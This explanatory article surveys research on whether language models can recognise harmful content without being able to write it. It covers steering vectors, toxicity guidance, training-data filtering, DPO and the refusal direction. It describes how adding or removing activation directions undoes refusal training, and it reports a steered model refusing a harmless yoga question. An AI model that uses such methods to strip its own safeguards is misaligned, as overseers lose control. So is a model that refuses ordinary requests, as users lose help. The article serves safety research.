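# Can an AI model understand harmful content without being able to produce it?

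## The question: two conditions a model would have to meet

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it, one piece of a word at a time. Chat assistants built on such models often receive harmful material. A user pastes in a threatening letter and asks what to do about it, a website passes along a post that may be hate speech, or somebody describes a plan to hurt a colleague. To respond well, the assistant has to recognise what the material is. But the same network reads the letter and writes the reply, and a network that has learned what threatening letters are like can in principle write one. Researchers in AI safety ask whether a model can have *receive-side understanding*, the ability to recognise, explain and reason about harmful content in its input, without *generate-side capability*, the ability to write such content, whether or not it normally does so.

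The expression "receive side" comes from the online discussion of a paper that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published in August 2025, on giving a model an "evil" vector during training. One participant doubted that the method did what it was supposed to do. If it is easy to get evil behaviour out of a model, the argument went, the model must contain a good deal of machinery for generating it. The same commenter hoped instead for models that understand evil only on the receive side, and named two conditions:

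- Given any harmful context, the model's output is harmless. (The *output condition*.)
- There is no simple vector that, added to the model, makes its output harmful. (The *vector condition*.)

The remark was brief and did not define "evil" or "simple". Making the conditions testable requires some knowledge of how a language model works internally.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second step transforms the list at each position separately. The layer adds the results to the list it received. Researchers call the list at a given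 layer and position an *activation*, which usually holds thousands of numbers, and they call the running sum across the layers the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

This architecture has no separate parts for reading and writing. The same layers that process the words of a threatening letter later process the reply.

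Training does not separate them either. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each token of a huge body of text from the tokens before it. The *next-token loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all positions. The loss at a position is about 1.39 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, and about 0.69 if it gave 0.5. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, in whatever way lowers the average.

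When a model trains on a news report that quotes a blackmail letter, recognizing the blackmail lowers the loss because it helps the model predict the later paragraphs, in which the victim goes to the police. The model also lowers the loss by giving the words of the letter itself a high probability. The program picks tokens from these same probabilities when it writes. A single objective therefore trains the model both to recognize blackmail and to write it, using the same text and the same parameters, so a developer who wants only recognition has to intervene.

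### Directions, probes and steering vectors

Many properties of text vary along lines, called *directions*, in the space of activations. Moving an activation along a direction strengthens or weakens the property. A harmless example, formal versus casual tone, shows the arithmetic using activations of only two numbers.

Suppose three formal sentences produce the activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and three casual sentences produce (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3). The formal average is (5, 2) and the casual average is (2, 3). Subtracting the casual average from the formal one gives (3, −1), which is a *steering vector* for formality. If a new casual sentence has the activation (2, 2), adding the vector gives (5, 1). This lies among the activations of the formal sentences, and the later layers process the text as if it were formal.

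The same line can also be used to read the model's activations. Each activation (x, y) gets a score of 3 × (x − 3.5) − (y − 2.5), where (3.5, 2.5) is the midpoint between the two averages, and the text is classified as formal if the score is positive. This rule sorts all six sentences correctly, and the new sentence scores −4 before steering and +6 after. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier of this kind, although researchers often fit its weights to labelled examples instead of using the difference of averages. Unlike a steering vector, a probe doesn't change what the model computes next.

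The method for real models is only slightly more complicated. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) take the average activation for answers that show a behaviour and subtract the average for answers that do not. They multiply the result by a number called the steering multiplier and add it to the residual stream while the model runs. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same subtraction to writing styles, with a separate vector for each layer.

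The toy example about tone has a real counterpart. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) studied slang in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model whose parameters are public. They gathered sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian in which the same word occurs both literally and as slang ("sick" for ill, and "sick" for a good-looking car), so that vocabulary alone could not distinguish the two uses. To find candidate directions, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a small number of active features from a list of 131,072. No single feature represented slang. One of the better ones was right 97% of the time when it was active, but it was active on only 24% of the slang. Still, nine features at a middle layer and ten at a deeper one ranked among the hundred most slang-related in all three languages. When the researchers shuffled the labels 10,000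 times, no shuffle produced more than seven such features. Steering with these shared features shifted the formality of the model's output in the three languages and in six others that were not used to find them.

In that last result, the features came from text the model was reading, and adding them changed the text it wrote. So reading and writing share some representations, at least for tone. Harmful content could work differently from slang, but a shared representation is a reasonable first guess.

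Steering has limits that will matter for the vector condition. It is unreliable. Braun and colleagues tested it on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions with a Llama 2 chat model. On average the vectors pushed answers the intended way, but for about a third of the questions they pushed the opposite way, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Steering worked best where the two groups of activations separated cleanly along the line, as they do in the toy example. Steering too strongly can also make the output incoherent. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) reproduces an output in which a strong push toward casual language produced repetitive text such as "ya kinda kinda kinda like" instead of an answer.

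Directions also overlap. Suppose the second number in the toy example represents the warmth of a text. Adding (3, −1) then makes the sentence more formal, but also has the unintended effect of making it a little colder. This overlap is called *entanglement*, and it is common in real models because they store more concepts than an activation has numbers. In the toy example, we can avoid it by adding (3, 0) instead, but in a real model we first have to know which other directions the vector overlaps with.

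### The conditions as measurements

To test the output condition, a researcher collects harmful contexts, lets the model respond to each, and has human raters or a classifier mark each response as harmful or harmless. The condition holds for that collection if the share of harmful responses stays under a limit set in advance. The test can't show that the condition holds for literally "any" context, since nobody can try them all. If none of 1,000 independent responses is harmful, the true rate is probably below about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), but only for contexts of the same sort. The collection should therefore include jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse.

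A model that answers every message with a blank line would meet the first condition, and it would also meet the vector condition if no vector could make it write anything else. Neither condition requires understanding, which the commenter took for granted, so any serious test has to measure understanding separately and report it next to the rate of harmful output.

Let R(v) be the share of a model's responses that are harmful when a researcher adds the vector v to its activations. The output condition requires R(0), the rate with nothing added, to be low. The vector condition requires R(v) to be low for every v within a stated limit. Any such limit includes the zero vector, so a model that meets the vector condition on a set of contexts also meets the output condition on that set. But a model can meet the output condition without meeting the vector condition. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls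 of Steering Vectors* (2026) gives an example in which a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters complied with harmful input in 4% of cases. Adding a vector for "self-awareness", a trait with no obvious connection to harm, raised the figure to 42%.

The unsteered model looks fairly safe on an output test alone, but the 42% shows how much harmful writing it could already do. A fixed list of numbers that encodes "self-awareness" is unlikely to contain instructions for anything dangerous, so whatever the steered model wrote must have come mostly from the model itself. The audit connects the effect to overlap between the steering vector and the *refusal direction*, along which a chat model's activations differ when it refuses and when it complies. Removing the overlapping part of the vector weakened the effect. This agrees with the 2024 finding that refusal training leaves a model able to generate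 harmful content. The vector condition concerns what a model could do, including harmful writing that the output condition misses because it covers only what the model does.

How strict the vector condition is depends on what counts as "simple". Without limits, no capable model could meet it, because someone who could choose a new vector for every token could force the model to output any text, and would be the real author of that text. In a sensible version, the researcher chooses the vector before seeing the context and uses the same one throughout. This version also limits the number of vectors and the size of each. A natural choice is to measure size relative to the typical length of an activation at the same layer. Very large vectors mostly produce incoherent text, so raters should count a response only if it is both coherent and harmful. The researcher could then report how the rate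 of harmful output rises with the permitted size, which is more informative than a pass or a fail.

The phrase "no vector" covers every possible vector, and nobody can check them all. Researchers can only search and report the worst case they find, and an unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than it seems. When Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviour from differently worded prompts, the vectors steered about equally well but often pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. One behaviour can therefore have many vectors, and the failure of one is little evidence about the rest. This makes it hard to show that a model *lacks* an ability, because a careless search can also find nothing in a model that has it.

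The condition also does not cover retraining. People who can add a vector to a model can usually also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning may restore abilities that no single vector would bring out. Meeting the vector condition would be a considerable achievement, but it would not prove that an ability is permanently gone.

### What "understanding" has to include

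"Understanding harmful content" can mean at least four things, and a model may be capable of some without the others. For example, a shopkeeper might receive an anonymous note saying that it would be a pity if the shop burned down.

Detecting is the least demanding. The model, or a probe on its activations, labels the note as a threat, and the model doesn't need to generate any text. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information; the model may still not use it when it replies.

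Explaining the note requires more than labeling it, because the model has to say why a sentence that seems polite is a threat. The model needs a further ability to answer questions about the note, such as who might have sent it, what the sender wants, and whether sending it is a crime. A model could label the note correctly and still get the explanation and all of these answers wrong.

Predicting consequences means working out what is likely to happen if the shopkeeper pays, ignores the note, or calls the police. This makes understanding hard to separate from production, because the model may need to predict what the sender will write next. It can do this in outline (probably a demand for money, with a deadline) or word for word, which means producing a second threatening note. Pretraining rewards word-for-word prediction. A receive-side model would have to predict the outline without being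 able to produce the wording, and it is not obvious where to draw the line between them. Explanation raises a milder version of the same problem, since a good account of why a fraudulent email convinces people is also, in part, advice on writing one.

How much of this a model needs depends on the job. Content moderation mostly requires detecting harmful posts, with some explanation when a user appeals. Replying safely to a person in danger requires much more. Someone who describes a partner's controlling messages may not have recognised them as abuse, and an assistant that recognises the pattern and can judge what the partner might do next will give better advice than one that detects only unpleasant words. A model may also need to detect bad intent in the person asking. The harm may be spread over several requests that are each innocent on their own. Casual phrasing can also hide a harmful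 purpose because, as Kialy and colleagues point out, models learn mainly from edited, standard text and often mishandle informal language.

These needs make deleting the knowledge outright unattractive. A model trained without any examples of threats would struggle to write a convincing one, but it would also be of little use to the shopkeeper.

### Who is in a position to add a vector

Most people who use a language model cannot add a vector to its activations. They send text to a company's servers and get text back, so they can influence the activations only through the words they choose. The output condition is the relevant safeguard against these users, and the contexts it covers include jailbreaks.

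By contrast, developers publish the parameters of *open-weight* models, so anyone who downloads one can run it and alter its activations at will. Much of the research depends on this. For Anthropic's *assistant axis*, researchers mapped the characters that several open-weight models can adopt as a "persona space" of neural activity, and linked Assistant-like behaviour to a pattern within it. The same access works equally well for harmful purposes. Steering a model by altering its activations may reduce its general ability only slightly, so we can't assume that a steered model will be too impaired to do harm. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a vector that worsens a model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend. Steering in either direction slightly lowered the model's accuracy on one test, and its results on 100 programming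 tasks did not differ significantly between the two directions.

The developer can add vectors as well, usually for good reasons, such as adjusting tone or character without retraining. The danger is that they do harm by accident, as with the "self-awareness" vector in the audit above, which covered six models from three families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) is more hopeful. It describes a way for developers to largely avoid the side effect on refusal by finding one direction and removing it from the vector before use. This depends on the developer wanting to avoid harm, so it doesn't stop anyone who uses steering to cause it.

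Fine-tuning can unintentionally shift activations. It changes the parameters and doesn't add a vector, but its effect can closely resemble adding a constant one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject and found a bias in the activations that revealed the subject. The bias was still detectable when the comparison started from the raw pretrained model, even though the difference then also included everything the model had learned in becoming a chat assistant.

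Fine-tuning can have bad results even when its content is not violent or hateful. In *The Evil Vector*, Aaronson discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. The models then praised Hitler and urged users to kill themselves. Aaronson writes that it was as though the training had grabbed hold of a single "good versus evil" vector. Experts the team had polled beforehand, who did not know the result, rated such an outcome extremely surprising.

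A model that met the vector condition would also be safe from accidents of this kind if they were shifts along a single direction, but the evidence only partly supports the idea that they are. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) used the average difference in activations between a misaligned, fine-tuned model and its original to increase or reduce the misbehaviour. The best vector correction left a misalignment score of about 50, compared with about 41 after further training on harmless examples. A single direction accounted for only some of what the fine-tuning had done.

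## 2019 to 2023: recognition could guide generation, and filtering harmful text weakened recognition

Researchers found a link between recognising and producing harmful text several years before anyone stated it as two conditions. From 2019 on, several groups tried to make language models produce less *toxic* text, defined in this research as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Some groups used a toxicity classifier to guide the model as it wrote. The technique also worked for many other traits, and it showed how a classifier can help produce what it recognises. Other groups removed toxic text from the training data and found that this made the model worse at recognising toxic language.

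### A recogniser and a general writer make a specialised writer

A language model gives every text a probability, written p(text). A recogniser estimates p(trait | text), the probability that a given text has some trait, such as a formal tone. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two:

p(text | trait) = p(text) × p(trait | text) / p(trait)

The left side describes a specialised generator, which writes only texts with the trait. The divisor p(trait), the share of the general model's texts that have the trait, is the same for every text, so researchers usually drop it and write p(text | trait) ∝ p(text) × p(trait | text), where ∝ means "is proportional to". A general generator and a recogniser therefore together define a specialised generator, even though neither was trained for that purpose.

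The simplest way to use the rule is to generate many texts and keep those that the recogniser accepts. Suppose a general model writes rhyming verse once in every 10,000 texts, and a recogniser accepts 99% of the verse and 0.1% of everything else. Out of a million texts, the recogniser accepts 99 of the 100 that are verse and about 1,000 of the others, so only about 9% of the texts it keeps are verse.

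That is 900 times the original share, but ten of every eleven accepted texts are still prose, because false alarms outnumber hits when a trait is rare. The model still has to write about 10,000 texts for each poem, though a person looking for a poem reads 11 texts instead of 10,000. A second recogniser with the same error rates would raise the share of verse to 99% if it made its mistakes independently of the first, but classifiers trained on similar data often make the same mistakes.

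This works much better when the trait is common. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, tried it with the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Human annotators judged that 11.1% of the texts fitted a target topic. Generating several texts and keeping the one with the best score raised this only to 15.8%. With positive or negative sentiment as the target, the same procedure raised the share from 19.3% to 41.5%. Their explanation is that GPT-2 writes, say, a negative sentence fairly often without any help, so a small batch of samples will probably contain one.

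### Guiding the model while it writes

Dathathri and colleagues therefore also intervened during the writing, with a method called PPLM. At each token, a recogniser scores the text, and the program calculates which small changes to the model's stored activations would raise the score. It makes three to ten such changes, then picks the next token from the altered model. An additional term keeps the output close to what the unaltered model would write. Without it, the text soon drifts into nonsense that the recogniser scores highly. In the topic tests, where the recogniser was only a list of words, steering raised the share of texts on topic to 46.9%, and steering combined with choosing the best of several texts raised it to 51.7%.

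For sentiment and toxicity, PPLM used a linear probe, a single-layer classifier on the model's own activations. Unlike a steering vector, PPLM recalculates its adjustment to those activations at every token.

To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues pushed the model's activations away from what their classifier recognised as toxic. On inputs other researchers had optimised to provoke racist output, the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. The effect was less clear on ordinary prompts that only named an ethnic or religious group. The share fell for two groups (from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%) and rose for the third, from 8% to 10%. They acknowledge in a note on ethics that nearly the same mechanism could make a model more toxic.

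Two later methods apply Bayes' rule to the model's output probabilities, one token at a time, without changing the activations. Suppose a sentence begins with "We", and the model gives "want" a probability of 0.6, "wish" 0.3 and "intend" 0.1. A recogniser of formal style estimates the probability that the finished sentence will be formal if it continues with each word, giving 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. Multiplying each word's two probabilities gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.08. Dividing these by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31, so "intend" is now three times as likely as before and "want" less than half as likely.

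In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained recognisers for this purpose that predict from the beginning of a text whether the whole will have the trait. In one test, GPT-2 was given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write a second line that had the right metre, rhymed, and ended a sentence. GPT-2 succeeded 0% of the time on its own, 21% after fine-tuning for the task, and 44% with guidance from the recognisers. Shakespeare's own lines scored 45%, since the automatic checker was strict about metre and rhyme. PPLM also scored 0%, because its recognisers for metre and rhyme were very poor.

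The couplets are the most relevant case for harmful text. Yang and Klein trained their recognisers on ten million texts generated by GPT-2, and these texts contained practically no correct couplets. Separate recognisers handled metre, rhyme and sentence endings, and each learned its part from texts that lacked the others. Together they guided the model to write correct couplets, although it almost never wrote them unaided and the recognisers had seen almost none.

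*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) made guidance much faster. Its recogniser is a language model with 345 million parameters, trained on comments labelled toxic or non-toxic so that it can write either kind on command. For each candidate token, the method compares its probability under the two labels and uses Bayes' rule to turn the comparison into a toxicity score. Two runs of the small model score the entire vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a run for every candidate. Guided this way, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 unguided and 3.116 with PPLM.

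Human raters scored 100 texts from each version for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 1.45 without guidance and 1.17 or 1.13 with it, depending on how the guide was trained, and the quality of the language did not decline. A guide trained on film reviews moved the average tone of passages continuing a book from 3.18 on a five-point scale up to 3.85 or down to 1.85. Krause and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to efficiently generate text with any attribute that a classifier can recognise accurately.

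### What recognition costs to convert

That suggestion goes further than the experiments, which dealt with tone, topic and verse, but Bayes' rule supports part of it. In the verse example, if we ignore the recogniser's mistakes, the general model gives any poem one ten-thousandth of the probability that a pure verse-writer would give it. Over a poem of 100 tokens, this is an average factor of only about 1.1 per token. Small changes to the token probabilities can therefore achieve what would otherwise take thousands of complete attempts.

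Two things keep the amount of computation high, and one is the generator. If p(text) were zero, no recogniser could help, because the product would also be zero. A language model's usual output step gives every token a probability above zero, so in practice no text is strictly impossible, but a text can be so improbable that generating it would take too long.

The other is what the recogniser can check. An insult does its harm by reading as an insult, so a recogniser that detects tone well is enough to select one. But a recogniser that detects only whether a text looks like a mathematical proof will pick out texts that resemble proofs, most of them wrong. Harmful text that has to be correct to work is more like a proof in this respect, so a toxicity classifier would be little help in producing it.

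Being able to recognise harmful text doesn't automatically let a model generate it, but it makes generation easier. A strict separation fails in principle because anyone can use a model that only recognises harm to guide another that writes general text. Neither the output condition nor the vector condition rules this out, since both concern what a single model writes. The practical question is how much effort this takes compared with other ways of getting the same text. The worry continues in *Safety Paradox* (2026), which argues that greater safety awareness can itself leave a language model vulnerable.

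### Removing toxic text from the training data

If guidance can only bring out text that a generator already has some chance of writing, the obvious remedy is to train the generator on clean text. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the test that most of this work used, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, split each in half, and had models generate 25 continuations of each first half, each up to 20 tokens long. Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments, scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The *toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

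This measure is strict. GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, but if all prompts were alike, it would reach that figure with only about 2.6% of its continuations being toxic. On toxic prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.88.

Gehman and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents. The toxicity probability fell to 0.59 on toxic prompts and 0.23 on the others. With PPLM, the probabilities were lower, at 0.49 and 0.17, but the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per prompt, which gave toxic text fewer chances to appear. No method was failsafe, and 327 of the prompts led every model they tested to produce at least one highly toxic continuation. They also estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's original training data were toxic, and asked whether further training can ever make a model fully forget such material.

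If toxic text is filtered out before pretraining, the model doesn't have to forget it later. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4, a large collection of web pages. They removed the more toxic documents using three different cut-offs for Perspective scores, then ran the test by Gehman and colleagues.

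| Highest toxicity score allowed in training | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Stricter filters produced less toxic models but removed a lot of data. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents in C4, although only 0.6% of C4 documents have a Perspective toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Nearly all the removed documents were therefore unlikely to be toxic, based on their Perspective scores. Even with this filter, toxic prompts led to toxic continuations in 41% of cases.

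Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, especially toxic text. With the strictest filter, the loss per token rose from 2.30 to 2.47 (7%) on the cleanest documents and from 2.62 to 3.52 (34%) on the most toxic ones. This means the probability the filtered model gave the correct next token was, as a geometric average, about 84% of the unfiltered model's on the cleanest documents and about 41% on the most toxic.

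Welbl and colleagues also report results for an unfiltered model of 417 million parameters, which help show whether the filtered model was simply worse because it had seen far fewer documents. The filtered model, more than three times as large, had a lower loss on clean text (2.47 against 2.55) but a much higher loss on toxic text (3.52 against 2.91). A general decline in quality would not produce this pattern, so the filter must have removed something specific to toxic language.

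### How much recognition suffered

The filter is partly meant to stop a model from predicting toxic text word for word, but a developer wants the model to keep its ability to recognize such text. Welbl and colleagues measured recognition by training a simple toxicity classifier on each model's activations. They report the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments it finds with the share of the comments it flags that are toxic. A perfect classifier scores 1. The score was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the most strictly filtered one.

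Welbl and colleagues call this a modest drop, which seems fair. The figures aren't on the same scale, but a filter that halved the toxicity probability lowered the F1 score by only 0.05, and some of that may come from the general loss of quality. The test was also lenient, because the classifier was trained on comments labelled for toxicity and so saw plenty of toxic text even when the underlying model had seen very little. The result shows only how easily a developer can teach detection afterwards. The study didn't test whether the filtered model could explain why a remark was insulting or say what the target might do next. The much larger rise in loss on toxic text suggests that prediction, at least, would have suffered more.

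Filtering also made models worse at handling some harmless text. Classifiers such as Perspective often mistake mentions of minorities, or minority dialects, for toxicity, so filters built on them remove such text too. The filtered models' loss rose more on sentences about actresses than about actors, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that other ways of reducing toxicity also impaired a model's ability to understand and complete text in African-American English. This is a serious defect in receive-side understanding, because someone who describes abuse in that dialect may get a worse answer as a result of a measure meant to make the model safer.

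The same bias makes the output figures harder to interpret. Perspective scored some texts from the most heavily detoxified models as very likely toxic, but human raters judged most of those texts harmless. Of the continuations from the most strictly filtered model that Perspective counted as toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human ratings confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity overall, but when toxicity is already low, the automatic score mostly reflects Perspective's own errors.

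In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) examined the trade-off on a larger scale. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on a different selection of data. To filter out toxicity, they removed documents with Perspective scores above a threshold, trying five thresholds between 0.3 and 0.95. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents. They tested the models separately for toxic output and for the ability to identify toxicity in three collections of offensive and inoffensive text. For the identification tests, they fine-tuned every model on the same examples, so any systematic difference had to come from pretraining.

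Removing toxic documents again made toxic output rarer, but it also made the models worse across other tasks. The inverse filter helped on particular tasks, and Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers consider one where it suits their purpose. Content moderation is an obvious candidate. In 2025, other researchers deliberately added toxic data.

Filtering out toxic documents harms models so much partly because it also removes good writing. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher text quality, on average, than documents with little toxicity. Books, which include novels with villains and histories that quote hateful speeches, were the most toxic source and also contained some of the best writing. When the researchers instead removed low-quality text, the models did better on most tasks and also produced more toxic text.

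### Labelling harmful text instead of removing it

As a compromise, two groups in 2023 left harmful text in the training data but marked it, so that the model could learn from it and still be steered away from writing it.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, marked the toxicity of training texts in two ways, either with a score or with a written instruction indicating whether the text was toxic. The instructions worked better. They lowered the toxicity probability by up to 61%, left accuracy on five standard language tasks intact, and improved the detection of biased text by 1.3% on four tests. The improvement in detection is small, but filtering had made Welbl and colleagues' models worse at a related task, detecting toxicity.

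Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the idea more broadly, to offensive comments, leaked personal information and poor computer code. In their method, *conditional training*, a separate model scores the training text according to human preferences, and the language model learns to predict each token given the score. The developer then supplies a good score when the finished model generates text. Conditional training reduced undesirable content by up to a factor of ten, including on prompts chosen to provoke it, and the models did as well on other tasks as models with standard pretraining. The method also worked much better than correcting a model after standard pretraining.

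That last comparison may explain an earlier failure. Gehman and colleagues tried toxicity labels in 2020, but only in additional training after GPT-2 was finished. The toxicity probability fell only from 0.88 to 0.84 on toxic prompts and from 0.48 to 0.44 on the rest. Labels seem to work better when the model has them from the start, although the models and data in these studies differ too much for a firm conclusion. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a longer account of conditional training, mentions later work that got good results on toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the data.

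Labelling does not, however, stop the model from learning to write harmful text. The next-token training loss still rewards the model for predicting toxic words after the label "toxic", so it learns p(text | toxic) as thoroughly as p(text | non-toxic).

Suppose a certain opening phrase leads to an insult in 2 of every 100 training documents, and the labels are always right. A model with standard training learns to continue the phrase with an insult about 2% of the time. A model trained with labels learns to produce the insult almost never after the good label and almost always after the bad one. Its normal output is cleaner than the standard model's, but the insult is easier to elicit because training has tied the harmful continuations to a single label.

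Labelling helps with the output condition as long as the developer controls the label. It doesn't help with the vector condition and may make that condition harder to meet. The label works by changing the model's activations, so the average difference between activations under the two labels would be an obvious steering vector to try. There is also a hint in the longer account of conditional training that the harmful ability remains accessible. It compares five ways of using preferences in pretraining, and conditional training was generally the best. But *unlikelihood training* did better when testers deliberately tried to provoke toxic output. Unlike labelling, that method penalises the model for giving undesirable text a high probability.

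The guide Krause and colleagues built in 2020 was a labelled model of this sort. It recognised toxic comments by comparing how well it could write them with how well it could write other comments, so its recognition depended directly on its ability to generate. A developer who wants a model to read harmful text in training without learning to write it has to change the loss on the harmful words themselves, as researchers began to do in 2025.

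## 2024: refusal training leaves harmful generation in place

To prevent harmful output, developers of chat assistants usually rely more on post-training than on the choice of pretraining data. Post-training is the later stage in which they turn a text predictor into an assistant and teach it to refuse harmful requests. This works fairly well by the output condition, since popular chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests. Whether these models also meet the vector condition depends on what post-training changes inside them. In 2024, researchers found that it changes surprisingly little, and that a single vector is often enough to make the models generate harmful content again.

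### Preference training steers around toxic components

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (January 2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce toxic text. They used GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers and no refusal training. They first fitted a linear probe to more than 560,000 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

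They then searched the second step of each layer, the one that transforms the activation at each position separately. In GPT-2 medium this step consists of 4,096 small units per layer. Unit *i* has a fixed vector kᵢ that determines when it switches on and a fixed vector vᵢ that it adds to the activation when it does. If x is the incoming activation, the output of the whole step is

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

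Here kᵢ · x measures how far x points along kᵢ, and σ is a function that stays close to zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones. Each vᵢ makes some words more likely and others less likely, and researchers can calculate which. The vectors closest in direction to the probe mostly promoted swear words and sexual terms. Others promoted contemptuous words such as "delusional", "arrogant", "disgrace" and "coward".

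These vectors contributed to toxic writing. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke it, GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting one of the vectors while the model wrote lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. So a direction fitted to recognise toxic comments also controlled how toxic the model's writing was, much as the shared slang features controlled formality.

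Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of post-training. Each training example is a prompt with two continuations, one preferred and one rejected. They created 24,576 of these pairs. They generated the toxic continuations with PPLM, the guidance method from 2019, using their probe as the recogniser.

For any continuation y, let r(y) be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The DPO loss for a pair is

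−log s(β × [r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where s is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. At the start both values of r are zero, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the clean continuation and halves that of the toxic one, the loss falls to 0.22 (with β = 1). The loss depends only on these relative changes. A toxic continuation that has gone from a probability of 2% to 1% has contributed its part to the improvement, and the model can still write it.

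After training, the toxicity score was 0.208, less than half the original. But the parameters had hardly changed. Every part of the model, including the vectors that promote toxic words, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart before training. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a nearly constant shift in the activation reaching the toxic units, which kept them from switching on. For example, suppose a unit switches on when k · x is positive, and a prompt used to give it a value of 2. A shift of −3 lowers that value to −1, so the unit stays off, although its vector still promotes toxic words as strongly as before.

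To confirm this, Lee and colleagues altered the trained model so that a few of these units switched on more easily. Without further training or any toxic text, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, about its original level. The training had bypassed the toxic components rather than erased them. The researchers suspect this is because DPO discourages a model from drifting far from its original version, in order to protect its other abilities.

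*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Lee also contributed to, corrected part of this account. It examined four models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers set the most toxic units in each original model to their post-DPO activity levels and left the others alone. This reduced toxicity by only 2.5% to 24% as much as DPO did, so silencing these units can't be the whole explanation. Most of DPO's reduction came from small shifts across all the units. About half of these pushed toward toxicity after training, but the other half outweighed them. The vectors from before and after training still had a cosine similarity of 0.99. DPO therefore still bypasses these vectors, but through changes that are more spread out than the earlier account suggested.

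### The refusal direction

GPT-2 medium only continues text and never refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, June 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models that do refuse. They came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

They defined the refusal direction as a difference in means, using the same subtraction as in the toy example about tone:

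r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Here μ is a model's average activation after reading a set of harmful or harmless instructions. Subtracting one average from the other gives a candidate vector for each layer and position, and the researchers kept the candidate that most affected refusal and least affected anything else.

Adding the vector r to a model's activations made it refuse harmless instructions. Asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally wrote about flexibility and back pain. With r added, it refused, writing that yoga could be dangerous without proper guidance. Nothing in r concerns yoga, so the model generated that justification to fit the refusal.

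Conversely, without this direction the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, while their other abilities changed little.

As with the "self-awareness" vector, the models must already have had the ability to write the harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction, r, from instructions alone, without any examples of harmful answers, and used the same vector whatever the subject of the request. The refusal direction controls whether the models use that ability, and refusal training had created or strengthened this control while leaving the ability unchanged.

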